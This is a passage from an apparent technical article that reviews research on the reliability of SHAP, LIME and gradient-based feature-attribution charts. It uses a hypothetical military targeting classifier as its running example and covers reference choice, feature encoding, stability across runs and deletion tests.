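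Bilodeau and colleagues tried to close that gap in two ways. For a family of very simple curves with one random coefficient, they proved that the sign of the bar disagrees with the direction of the curve in between a quarter and a half of cases. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and tested how well the attributions indicated whether a moderate increase in a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the tests. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but not on images. These results are evidence that the theorem matters in practice, at least for neural networks. The experiments did not include decision trees.

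People draw the conclusions that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trial eligibility rules in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' survival figures.

### Putting the question to the classifier

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first define exactly what they want to know and then run the classifier on inputs chosen to answer that question. For the man with a score of 80, a user might ask whether he would still be a suspect without the phone contact. One run with C set to 0 gives 20, so the answer is no. SHAP also does this run when it computes the bars, but it averages the result with others, so the bars don't show it.

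Removing each of a dozen sources in turn takes 12 runs, and removing every pair takes another 66. Features with many possible values need more runs. In one of Bilodeau and colleagues' examples, a user wants to know whether a 5% change in any of ten features can move the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 random runs detect such sensitivity more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. That is fewer than the 60,000 inputs used for each of Patel's SHAP explanations of the income model, which combined 1,500 sets of features with 40 reference people.

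The method requires the reviewer to say what "wrong" means. Setting C to 0 represents a man who never called the listed number, but all three sources in the example depend on his phone. If the phone is his brother's, the reviewer must remove the calls, the site visits and the chat group, and the score is 10. If somebody misread one number in the call log, the reviewer removes only C, and the score is 20. A general-purpose chart cannot show which score applies, because that depends on which mistake the reviewer suspects.

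### What the reviewer must already know about the model

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines what a chart adds to the score alone. A reviewer who knows that a man scored 80 can rule out every classifier that would have given him a different score. The chart lets the reviewer rule out more classifiers. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if ruling these out narrows down how the classifier might score other people.

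By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The bars depend on the classifier's average score and on its scores for real or invented people who share at least one exact value with the man. If the features are finely measured quantities, practically nobody else in a sample shares an exact value with him. A tree of unlimited depth can give each of those other people a separate leaf, so they could have any scores at all, whatever the man's chart looks like. Charts for a hundred people don't help, because the same construction works for any finite number of people.

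The result changes if the reviewer knows that the tree is shallow. A tree with three levels of forks has at most eight leaves, so it cannot treat every person as a special case, and the bars then rule out some ways of scoring other people. Similarly, gradients become informative only once there is a known limit on how fast they can change. Günther and colleagues conclude that a supplier should provide such facts about the model with the explanation.

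Günther and colleagues' standard is strict because it counts only what the reviewer can exclude with certainty. A sensible reader of charts would work with probabilities, a case they leave to future research. The standard is also lenient, because an explanation passes if it excludes anything substantial, even if this is no use to the reader. For example, knowing that a model consists of 500 shallow trees would satisfy few reviewers, since the sum of the trees can still be very complicated.

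### Two sources that always agree

So far the classifier has been fixed. A different problem arises when the data do not determine which classifier the training program should produce. Let A mean that a known member follows a man on Instagram and B that a known member is among his Facebook contacts, and suppose that in the training data everyone has both or neither. These three formulas then score everybody in the data alike, with 80 for people who have both and 10 for the rest:

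| Formula | Bars for A and B | Score if A is wrong | Score if B is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 70A | 70 and 0 | 10 | 80 |
| 10 + 70B | 0 and 70 | 80 | 10 |
| 10 + 35A + 35B | 35 and 35 | 45 | 45 |

No amount of such data can show which formula is best. The training program may settle on one because of a random seed or the order of the columns. Each chart is still faithful to its own formula, and the differences between the charts matter because, if the Instagram record turns out to belong to somebody else, the man is no longer a suspect under the first and third formulas but remains one under the second. The bars predict the new scores correctly here because none of the formulas has a joint effect, but they cannot show that Instagram is better evidence than Facebook.

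Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem about feature rankings. They want a ranking to be faithful, stable and complete. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do. A stable ranking is the same for every retrained copy of the model. A complete ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties. This differs from the adding-up property, which many papers also call completeness.

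The proof starts with two copies of the model, one that gives feature A a taller bar than feature B and one that does the reverse. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, say A above B. A stable ranking must then keep that order for both copies, which is unfaithful to the second copy, where B has the taller bar. Caraker and colleagues state the theorem for overall importance, the average size of a feature's bars across many people, but the same argument works for one person's chart if two copies of the model order the bars differently.

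The proof and some 300 supporting results are written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The main theorem assumes only that two copies of the model disagree. Lean cannot establish whether this is true of any particular model, but there is a good argument that it often will be. If two features are interchangeable in the data and the training program treats all features alike, neither order of the two should be more common than the other.

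To see how often this happens, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features had its order reversed in more than a tenth of the models. This was true of 40 of the 43 datasets with at least 20 features, but only 12 of the 34 with fewer. The 68% is a poor guide to how often the top bar changes. A single unstable pair was enough for a dataset to count, and datasets with many features have many pairs, some near the bottom of the ranking, where a reversal hardly matters.

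A lending simulation by the same researchers is more directly relevant to individual charts. They gave 10,000 invented loan applicants five correlated income features, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 applicants refused a loan, the main reason for the refusal depended on which model was used. Correlation does not always have this effect. In real data from the company Lending Club, three pairs of features were correlated, but the ranking within each pair did not change because one feature was clearly more important than the other.

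### Averaging over models

To reduce reversals in feature rankings, Caraker and colleagues propose training many copies of the model, averaging their attributions, and reporting a tie when the difference between two features is too small to be reliable. This changes the explanation but not the deployed model. They recommend at least 25 copies, which they say usually brings reversals below 1%. In Taiwanese credit card data, however, one pair of almost identical monthly bills still changed places 16% of the time with 25 copies.

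The averaged bars for A and B would each be about 35, a tie, which fairly describes what the data support. But suppose the installed classifier is 10 + 70A. The averaged chart then has a bar of 35 for Facebook, which the classifier never uses. If the reviewer finds that the Facebook record is wrong, the man's score should fall to 45 according to the chart, but it stays at 80. Caraker and colleagues say that a tie is not unfaithful, because it puts neither feature first. That works for rankings, but a contribution chart also shows bar lengths, which here do not describe the classifier that scored the man.

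SHAP can produce the same tie from a single model if the software fills in missing features by averaging only over people who resemble the man. Knowing A then reveals B, so the two get equal bars under all three formulas, even those that ignore one of them. This does not settle what happens when the sources usually, but not always, agree. Caraker and colleagues prove that their theorem still applies to this kind of SHAP if the two features have equal effects and symmetrical causal roles.

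Merging the two bars avoids much of the difficulty. One bar of 70 for "known members among online contacts" is correct for each of the three formulas and does not change when engineers retrain the model. But the reviewer can no longer see which record the classifier relies on, and must rerun the classifier without one of the records to find out.

### A decisive source with no bar

João Marques-Silva, a computer scientist who works on logical proofs about classifiers, and his colleagues have made the most sustained attack on Shapley values as explanations. They begin with cases in which everybody can see what decides the outcome. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give an example with two yes/no features. Converted to targeting scores, it looks like this:

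| Present in the person's record | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| V | 90 |
| C | 70 |
| C and V | 70 |

Everyone with phone contact (C) scores 70, whether or not he has been to a watched site (V). For a man with both features, C alone therefore guarantees the score, and V makes no difference. Yet if the reference group contains the four combinations of C and V in equal numbers, SHAP gives C a bar of 0 and V a bar of +10.

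The arithmetic is correct. The average score of all four groups is 60. Adding C first raises the expected score from 60 to 70, and adding it after V lowers the score from 80 to 70, so C's average contribution is zero. V adds 20 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its average contribution is 10. The chart of a man who has phone contact thus depends on the scores of 10 and 90 in the table, which belong to people without it.

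In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) examined all 65,534 functions that use four yes/no features to determine a yes/no outcome that can vary. They call a feature irrelevant to a person's outcome if it belongs to no minimal set of features whose values guarantee that outcome. In 62% of the functions, SHAP gave an irrelevant feature a larger value, ignoring signs, than a relevant one for at least one combination of feature values. In 2%, an irrelevant feature had the largest value.

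Those percentages count a function if a failure occurs for even one of the 16 kinds of people it classifies. When each kind of person is counted separately, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in about 10% of cases and came first in fewer than two in a thousand. Most of the 65,534 functions are unlike anything engineers would get from real data. But *The Explanation Game* and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) construct similar failures for models with continuous inputs and outputs, so the problem is not confined to yes/no features.

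Marques-Silva and colleagues would keep Shapley's formula but change the quantity that SHAP averages, which they see as the source of the problem. SHAP averages the expected score when only some features are known. Their replacement is 1 if the known features guarantee the outcome and 0 if they do not. With this change, C gets 1 and V gets 0 in the table above. For the man with a score of 80 in the running example, if the outcome is his status as a suspect, C and V each get 1/2 and G gets 0.

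These numbers show which sources were enough to make the man a suspect, which a reviewer might well want to know. But they no longer divide up the score, and for a large classifier it is hard to determine whether a set of features guarantees an outcome for every possible person. The researchers' own program checks only a sample of records, so its results are exact for the sample but may be wrong about the classifier.

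### The narrower question that Shapley values answer

None of these results shows an error in the Shapley values themselves. Caraker and colleagues stress that SHAP computes them correctly for each model. The bar of 35 correctly gives what C adds on average over all orders of arrival. In the table with the 70s and the 90, C's bar of 0 is also correct, because it averages a gain and an equal loss.

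In some models this average is also what the reviewer wants. If a score is a sum of separate contributions from each source, SHAP recovers each contribution exactly, measured from the reference group's average. Günther and colleagues describe such models as the prime example of SHAP's success. If the reference group is a single person, each bar in such a model equals the drop in the score when that source's value is replaced with the reference person's. Engineers can check how closely a chart matches this by removing one source at a time and comparing the drops in the score with the bars.

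Even when there are joint effects, a source with a nonzero bar must affect the score in at least one combination, because under the Shapley axioms a source that never makes a difference gets a bar of zero. This holds if the software fills in missing features without regard to the others, but not if it averages over similar people, as the Facebook bar showed. A bar of zero does not show that a source has no effect, since even a decisive source may have one.

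Günther and colleagues see some use in explanations of this kind. An engineer who finds a tall bar for a plainly irrelevant feature, such as the day a clerk entered the record, has good reason to look for a bug, and loses only an afternoon if there isn't one. A reviewer who relies on the chart to decide whether a man may be attacked needs a much firmer basis, and so needs to know exactly what the bar measures.

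### A cause of the score is not a cause in the world

Removing C from the record lowers the score by 60 points, so in that sense phone contact is a cause of the score. This doesn't mean that phone contact makes anyone a member of an armed group, or that a man who stops calling has left it. The classifier has learned which features accompany the label in its training data, but not why they do. Günther and colleagues note a similar risk in medicine, where a doctor may be tempted to read the bars in a SHAP chart as a guide to what would happen to the patient if someone acted on the highlighted feature.

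A member of an armed group may change phones to avoid surveillance, while a father whose family has fled bombing may change both phone and address because they have lost everything. If the classifier adds points for frequent changes of phone and address, a faithful chart will show the same tall bar for both men. The bar correctly shows what raised their scores, but it cannot show why either man changed his phone, which the reviewer needs to find out.

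Phone contact can be good evidence of membership without causing it, just as smoke is good evidence of fire. The reviewer needs to know whether the calls are good evidence in this man's case, and the bar doesn't measure that either. A classifier can give heavy weight to weak evidence, for example because the engineers' data included few civilians with similar records.

Finding real causes requires other methods, and correlated features make this harder. Caraker and colleagues consider an experiment that changes one feature to separate its effect from another's. If the two features remain correlated during the experiment, the number of observations needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ)², where ρ is the remaining correlation. A correlation of 0.9 thus requires 25 times as many observations as one of 0.5. If the experiment removes the correlation completely, the original correlation no longer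 matters. For a targeting score, that could mean having randomly chosen residents telephone a militia commander, which an army is unlikely to do.

The training labels may also be wrong. If the engineers' list of supposed members includes lorry drivers who delivered food to the group's bases, the classifier will learn to recognise lorry drivers, and a driver's chart may show a tall bar for visits to those bases. That bar can be perfectly faithful, but it explains only why the man resembles the people on the list, who may not be members.

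## Experiments on how far the chart changes while the person's data stay the same

Before a program can draw a contribution chart, an engineer has to choose a reference, a way to fill in absent features, a grouping of features into sources, an encoding for quantities such as age, a number of samples and a method. Each choice can change the bars while the man's record and his score of 80 stay the same. Sometimes the change is noise, which more computing time can reduce. It can also occur because the new chart shows a different comparison, and the engineer can't find out which comparison the reviewer needs by running more computation.

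### The reference

So far the running example has compared the man with somebody who has none of the three features and scores 10. Suppose the watched site is a market where much of the town shops, and the engineer compares him with people who also go there. Such a person has V alone and scores 15. For anyone with V, the formula 10 + 10C + 5V + 50CV + 5G simplifies to 15 + 60C + 5G. Phone contact now adds 60 points and the chat group 5, while the site visits add nothing, because the man and the reference person have them in common. Other references give different bars again:

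| Features of the reference person | Reference score | Bar for C | Bar for V | Bar for G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 35 | 30 | 5 |
| V | 15 | 60 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 55 | 5 |
| G | 15 | 35 | 30 | 0 |

All four sets of bars are correct. The top row shows why the man scores higher than a resident with nothing incriminating on record. The row for V shows why he scores higher than the other shoppers, which a reviewer who knows about the market would want to know. He would score only 25 without the site visits, so the classifier does use them, even though their bar in the row for V is zero.

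Contribution charts usually show the starting value, but that value doesn't identify the reference. The rows for V and G both start at 15 and end at 80. With V as the reference, phone contact accounts for nearly all of the difference, while with G, site visits account for almost half.

If the reference is a group, the bars are averages over its members. If half the group has nothing and half has only V, the bars are 47.5, 15 and 5. An engineer can shrink the bar for site visits by adding more shoppers to the group, regardless of what the man did at the site.

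The chart can change in this way even without joint effects. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) gives the example of a model that adds its four inputs. For the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, a reference of zeros gives SHAP values of 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the reference is instead 100 random points spread evenly between 0 and 10, each input averages about 5, so the SHAP values are about −4, −3, −2 and −1, and the fourth input's bar goes from the longest to the shortest.

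Integrated gradients is usually run from a single reference point, often a row of zeros. An input of zero then gets no bar because it equals the reference. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) shows this effect in images, where black is zero and dark objects don't show up. In a targeting score, a zero can be evidence in a man's favour. Suppose a classifier adds 4 points for each night a phone spends near a base, the average resident of the district spends three nights there, and the man spends none. He gets a bar of −12 if the reference is the average resident, but no bar if it is a row of zeros, so the reviewer doesn't see this evidence in his favour.

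Most experiments on references for gradient methods date from before 2025. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) tested a range of references with four attribution methods on tabular data. The choice of reference could dramatically affect the quality of the attributions, and no reference was best in every case. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which changing the reference from zero to the average reversed the sign that integrated gradients gave most features. Bilodeau and colleagues found that a reference of zeros generally did worse than one made of each feature's lowest value. *IG2* (2024), which proposes a variant of integrated gradients, still found no consensus on the best reference.

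Sarpong and Commey argue that this sensitivity is correct behaviour, because different references correspond to different questions. They fault researchers only for not stating the reference or for presenting their result as the only valid one. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, and for a reviewer it means a chart without a named reference is incomplete.

### Filling in absent features

Two engineers who agree on a reference group can still get different bars if one fills in absent features from the whole group and the other only from members who share the man's known features. Suppose the group has 100 people: 80 have none of the features, 10 have C and G, and 10 have all three. Their average score is 18.5, so the bars must add up to 61.5:

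| Absent features filled in from | Bar for C | Bar for V | Bar for G |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole group | 28.0 | 29.5 | 4.0 |
| Members who share the known features | 11.3 | 38.8 | 11.3 |

Filling in from the whole group means scoring some combinations that nobody in it has, such as phone contact without the chat group, but it keeps the chat group's bar close to the 5 points that the formula gives it. Under the other approach, the chat group's bar is as long as the one for phone contact, because everyone in the whole group who has one also has the other, so knowing one reveals the other. Site visits get the longest bar because everyone in the whole group who has them scores 80.

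The whole-group bars show how the classifier responds to its inputs, while the matched bars show how much each fact would change an observer's estimate of the score. The whole-group bars are more useful to a reviewer who suspects an error in the chat records, because correcting that error would change an input to the classifier but not the habits of the population.

Sarpong and Commey recommend the whole-group version as the default for tabular data, and recommend discussing the other version when features are inherently related, such as when one column is computed from another. They also report a theorem that the two versions can differ by any factor when features are perfectly correlated. According to *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), engineers usually use their software's default version.

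That paper also has some evidence that the choice can be harmless. Its method combines many people's SHAP values into one curve per feature and tests how well the curves predict. Switching TreeSHAP to the matched version changed the result from 0.814 to 0.813 in one test and from 0.857 to 0.859 in another. But the curves average over many people, so the bars on individual charts could have changed much more.

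### From features to sources

An engineer can draw one bar per source either by adding up SHAP's bars for that source's features or by treating each source as one unit in the SHAP calculation. The earlier 60-point bonus required two features from phone records and one from location data. Phone records got 40 of those points with the first method and 30 with the second.

The gap grows with the number of features. If the bonus required nine features from phone records and one from location data, adding up the bars would give the phone records 54 points and the location data 6, while the unit method would still give each 30. For yes/no features and a reference person who has none of them, the two methods agree only if every joint effect stays within one source or uses the same number of features from each source involved. Otherwise, the source the engineers divided into more columns gets a longer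 bar. Removing either source would lower the man's score by all 60 points, so equal bars describe his case better.

Engineers often convert one categorical feature into several yes/no columns, which causes a related difficulty. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, give the example of a medical model with one column for "smoker" and another for "non-smoker". A non-smoker's chart may count the same fact in both columns or in only one. Hwang, Bell and colleagues therefore add up the bars of all the columns made from one feature. Patel avoided the problem by computing bars for the income model's 12 original features rather than for the 106 columns the classifier used, 15 of which were for occupation.

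Treating groups as units may also make the bars steadier. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) describes a method for time series that groups related measurements and stretches of time. The paper takes one case from each of four datasets and explains each case with ten different reference sets. The grouped bars stayed very similar across the reference sets, while KernelSHAP's varied more than those of any other method tested. This evidence is thin because it covers only one case per dataset.

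### Encoding

A classifier can receive a man's age as 34, as "30 to 39" or as "under 50". Hwang, Bell and colleagues studied how this choice affects SHAP, partly because a supplier could choose the age bands to hide a feature. They trained a model to predict which Virginia residents earn more than $50,000 a year. For one man, age had the longest bar in the SHAP chart. When the researchers sorted ages into 12 bands of equal width and replaced his exact age with a typical age for his band, leaving the classifier unchanged, age fell to fifth place. In other experiments it moved by as many as 20 places, but in those the researchers retrained the model for each encoding, so some of that movement reflects a different classifier.

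An example chosen to illustrate a problem doesn't show how common it is. Patel ran a more controlled test, with a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) trained on American census data from 1994. Patel froze the forest and explained its predictions for the same 120 people with exact ages and with ages sorted into 3, 5 or 10 bands. The bands had either equal widths or equal numbers of people. Patel also re-ran KernelSHAP and LIME on the exact ages to see how much the bars move when nothing changes. The table compares the typical change in the age bar with this re-run noise:

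| Age bands | Change in SHAP's bar, percentage points | SHAP's change as a multiple of its noise | LIME's change as a multiple of its noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 2.15 | 59 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 0.33 | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| 10, equal width | 0.12 | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers | 0.62 | 17 | 1.2 |
| 5, equal numbers | 0.36 | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| 10, equal numbers | 0.09 | 2.4 | 0.1 |

SHAP's age bar moved by more than its noise in all six conditions, while LIME's did so in only two. The multiple of 59 is large partly because SHAP varied so little between runs, by about 0.04 of a percentage point. The largest typical change was about two percentage points, and with ten bands the change was too small to see on a chart. The order of the bars was also fairly steady. In every condition, the typical person had the same three features at the top as before. With three bands of equal width,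 though, age moved by at least one place for 80% of people. A drop from first place to fifth would have been unusual in Patel's data, although one forest and one feature can't show how often it happens elsewhere.

Patel also proved that, for KernelSHAP, sorting ages into bands is the same as explaining the original classifier with changed ages for both the person and the reference group. With three bands of equal width, everyone under about 41 counts as 29. A man of 40 therefore gets the same chart as a man of 29 who is otherwise like him. His age bar changes because the classifier received a different age, not because of a flaw in SHAP.

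Checking only the predictions would miss most of these changes to the chart. Depending on the condition, the prediction crossed the $50,000 line for only 0.8% to 5.8% of people, and the typical change in probability was at most about half a percentage point. Yet for 45% to 94% of people, SHAP's age bar moved by clearly more than noise while the prediction stayed on the same side of the line. So if an engineer changes an encoding and the classifier is as accurate as before, the charts may still have changed.

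LIME may have responded less than SHAP for reasons other than robustness. SHAP's bars must add up to the new score, while LIME can absorb a change in the score by shifting its starting value. LIME's straight line may also smooth over the steps between age bands, or its noise may hide the change. Patel's experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

### Running the program again

LIME draws new random copies of the person's record at every run, so its bars vary even when nothing else changes. In Patel's re-runs with exact ages, the age bar's share of the total length of all the bars changed about five times as much with LIME as with SHAP.

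*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) tested how far down a chart the order of the bars is reliable. The researchers ran each method 50 times on each of 50 cases from four public datasets. This gave every feature 50 bars per case, and they measured how much the spread of each feature's bars overlapped with the next feature's. Starting at the top, they counted how many features had clearly separate bars. With a random forest, SHAP's count was at least as high as LIME's in every case on two of the datasets, and in 96% and 74% of cases on the other two. LIME's count was at least as high as SHAP's in no cases on the first two datasets, and in 16% and 36% of cases on the others. Three other types of classifier gave similar results.

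Other comparisons had similar results. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) found a lower stability index for LIME than for SHAP on models of customer loss, credit risk and staff turnover. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) found that LIME's stability depended heavily on the classifier. The datasets on which it was stable with a neural network often differed from those on which it was stable with decision trees (correlation 0.43).

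SHAP's advantage depends on keeping the reference group fixed. On two of the datasets used by Conti and colleagues, its bars were practically identical in all 50 runs. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, instead drew a new reference group of 100 training records for each run, 100 being a common size in SHAP's own tutorials. They explained each person's prediction five times with the same trained model. With one type of neural network, the top bar changed this often:

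| Dataset | People explained | Top feature not the same in all five runs | Top feature differed between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit applicants | 198 | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes tests | 79 | 11.4% | 5.9% |
| Loan defaults (*Give Me Some Credit*) | 9,000 | 67.7% | 42.9% |

The loan default model had only ten features, so KernelSHAP could evaluate all 1,024 combinations, and the new reference groups probably caused the model's high figures. Charts for neural networks also tended to vary more than charts for decision trees. The bars' lengths changed little between runs by the researchers' measure, so many of the reversals were probably between bars of nearly equal length. On the loan data, several types of model gave less stable charts for confident predictions, with very high or very low probabilities, than for predictions near 50%.

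A larger reference group makes the chart more stable. On the loan data, the top three features differed in 49% of comparisons with 100 reference records and in 19% with 1,600. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) had already recommended using as many records as practical. Another common remedy, summarising the training records as 100 typical profiles, made the bars vary much less. But on the loan data, the resulting top three differed from those computed with the full training data in 78% to 90% of comparisons, because the summary had changed the reference against which each person was compared.

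Most of this noise is avoidable in a chart with one bar per source. Five sources have only 32 combinations, and trying all of them with a fixed group of 1,000 people gives bars that are exact for that group. This takes 32,000 runs of the classifier, about half as many as each of Patel's SHAP explanations took.

Retraining the classifier also changes the charts. Hwang, Lee and colleagues found that retraining generally changed them more than new reference groups did on the two smaller datasets, and less on the two larger ones. Averaging the charts over retrained classifiers would remove this variation, but the result would no longer describe the installed classifier, as in the example of the two correlated online contacts. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that different types of model can have different SHAP values even for cases where their predictions agree.

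### Different methods for the same score

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) drew attention to how often methods explain the same prediction differently. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5 across six methods and four tasks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The results depended heavily on what was compared. LIME and KernelSHAP had a correlation of 0.90 on images divided into segments, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of 0.001 on single pixels.

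Much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. For instance, gradient times input and SHAP disagree about the running example because gradient times input counts the joint bonus twice, while SHAP divides it between the features. *GRANITE* (2026) cites earlier work that traces most disagreement to how methods treat joint effects and correlated features. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking first that both methods explain the same output with the same features, then that they use the same reference and fill in absent features in the same way, and finally how much sampling error each has. Only a difference that remains after these checks is a real disagreement.

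*XALIGN* (2026) is a visual display of where TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME agree. On German credit data, the three methods gave similar patterns for the loan's length and size and the state of the applicant's current account. Elsewhere they differed in the size or even the direction of a feature's effect. *XALIGN* treats agreement as evidence that an explanation is not an artefact of one technique, and suggests that analysts look more closely at disagreements before acting on a prediction.

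Agreement between methods deserves less weight than that suggests. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both compute Shapley values, so a match between them mostly confirms the arithmetic. Methods can also agree on a number that doesn't show how far the score would fall without a feature. SHAP, integrated gradients and LIME with p = 0.5 all give phone contact a bar of 35, but the man's score falls by 60 points without it. Disagreement is more useful to an analyst, since it often reveals a joint effect or a correlation that a single chart wouldn't show.

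### What a display could show

The simplest improvement is to state the reference in words, such as "compared with people who also visit the market." A label like "average score 15" is ambiguous because the people who visit the market and the people in the chat group both average 15. A display could also show two references side by side. If the bar for site visits shrinks from 30 to 0 when the comparison changes from people with nothing on record to people who visit the market, the reviewer can see that the visits don't set the man apart from other shoppers.

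Intervals can show how much the bars vary between runs. Hwang, Lee and colleagues give an example for a German credit applicant whom the model rated a bad risk with a probability of 94%. These are four of the features from five runs:

| Feature | Median bar | Range of the bar | Range of its rank | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 |
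| Current account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Amount of credit | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 of 5 |

No feature was in the top three in more than three runs, and two of the runs had no top-three feature in common. Someone who saw only one of these charts could not have known this. This applicant is an extreme case, though. The median applicant had three features that were in the top three in at least four runs. On the loan data, one explanation took about ten seconds on a single graphics processor, so five runs would fit within an analyst's three minutes.

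Where intervals overlap heavily, the display could show the bars as tied instead of ranking them. Conti and colleagues describe a way to find groups of tied features. When LIME was applied to customer-loss data, the top four features were clearly separate from the rest in only about 30% of cases, but the top six were clearly separate in about 60%. Drawing a line under the sixth bar would then reflect the results more accurately than ranking the bars from one to six.

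An interval from repeated runs measures only the variation caused by the program's random steps. If an engineer computes the running example exactly against the market's shoppers, every run gives 60, 0 and 5, and the intervals have no width. Against people with no features, every run gives 35, 30 and 5. Averaging the two charts, or stretching one interval to cover both, would produce bars that fit neither comparison. The chart's caption should therefore include the choice of reference, how the program filled in absent features, and whether it treated each source as one unit. Sarpong and Commey's checklist for researchers has ten such items, which is too many for a three-minute review, but these three fit on one line.

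## Experiments that test whether the bars match the model

A chart can be identical on every run and have a complete caption, yet still misrepresent the classifier. To check for this, researchers delete the features with the longest bars, scramble the model, plant a rule whose effect they know, or intervene inside the model. All of these tests can give misleading results, and most are used to evaluate a method over many cases, whereas a reviewer has to judge a single chart about one man.

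### Deleting the features with the longest bars

A deletion test removes features in the order of their bars. The tester replaces the top feature with a neutral value, such as its average in the training data, and records the new output, then does the same for the top two together, the top three and so on. If the order is right, the output should change faster than when the tester picks features at random. For the man in the running example, SHAP ranks phone contact first. Deleting it lowers his score of 80 by 60 points, while deleting a randomly chosen source lowers it by 40 on average.

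Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, applied the test to 5,964 shipments of HIV medicines, test kits and other health supplies. Six models, including three neural networks and two collections of decision trees, predicted from 47 features whether a shipment travelled by air or by truck or ship. The researchers explained 20 trained copies of each model, every one with a different random seed. They ranked the features by the average length of their bars, deleted the top five and measured how far the predicted probability of air freight moved:

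| | SHAP's top five | LIME's top five | Five random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change, features set to their averages | 18.3 points | 16.3 points | 4.7 points |
| Predictions flipped, features set to their averages | 22.5% | 17.8% | 5.2% |
| Average change, values drawn from the training data | 19.3 points | 17.9 points | 5.9 points |

The result holds for every model when features are set to their averages. The smallest change for any model was 14.0 points with SHAP's ranking and 9.2 with LIME's, while the largest with random deletion was 7.2.

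A ranking can do far better than a random order, though, just by separating the useful features from the useless ones, even if it puts the useful ones in the wrong order. Balfaqih and Arief report that, in all the models, most of the 47 features barely matter. If only five mattered, a random choice of five would miss all of them more than half the time.

The ranking also varies between copies of a model trained with different seeds. Balfaqih and Arief compared the top five features of every pair of copies, dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in either. The two tree models averaged 0.80 and 0.76, so two copies usually shared four or five of their top five features. A small neural network averaged only 0.38, or between two and three shared features. Across different types of model, the average was 0.44, although their accuracies differed by less than four percentage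 points. Since each ranking did well on its own model, the researchers conclude that the disagreement reflects real differences between the models.

This kind of test checks only the order of the bars. For the man in the running example, SHAP produces bars of 35, 30 and 5, and gradient times input produces bars of 60, 55 and 5. Both methods put the sources in the same order, so they get the same score.

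### Records that describe nobody

The tester has to replace a deleted feature with some value. In the freight data, 43 of the 47 features are yes/no indicators, including one for each destination country. About one shipment in eight went to Nigeria, so setting the Nigeria indicator to its average gives it a value of about one-eighth, which no real shipment can have.

Balfaqih and Arief repeated the test with values drawn at random from the training data, which keeps every indicator at 0 or 1. The gap remained, as the bottom row of the table shows, and SHAP's ranking beat all 20 random orders for each of the 120 trained models. But the program draws each value separately, so a shipment can still have two destinations or none.

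Targeting data would have the same problem. Suppose a man made 60 calls last month, 20 of them to a listed phone, and the average resident made 12 calls in total. If the tester changes only his total, setting it to the average, the record shows 12 calls in total but 20 to a listed phone, which is impossible. No such record appeared in the training data, so the classifier's output for it may be close to arbitrary. A large drop in the score could mean that the total matters, or only that the record is unrealistic.

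*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) describes an early remedy for this problem called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues published in 2019. The tester deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training image, trains a new model on the altered images and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the training images also have gaps, the gaps no longer make the test images unlike the training data. But ROAR evaluates a method as a whole and, as Tomsett and colleagues point out, cannot assess an individual explanation. It also tests a different model from the one in use. If two features carry the same information, the retrained model can use the remaining one, and accuracy hardly falls even if the installed model relied on the deleted one.

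In later versions, researchers tried to avoid retraining. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) notes that the shape of the deleted area can itself reveal what was in the picture, and that a test called ROAD addresses this by filling the gaps with estimated values. However, *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found a trade-off in images, where the replacements that remove the most information also make the image least realistic.

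### Scores too high to move

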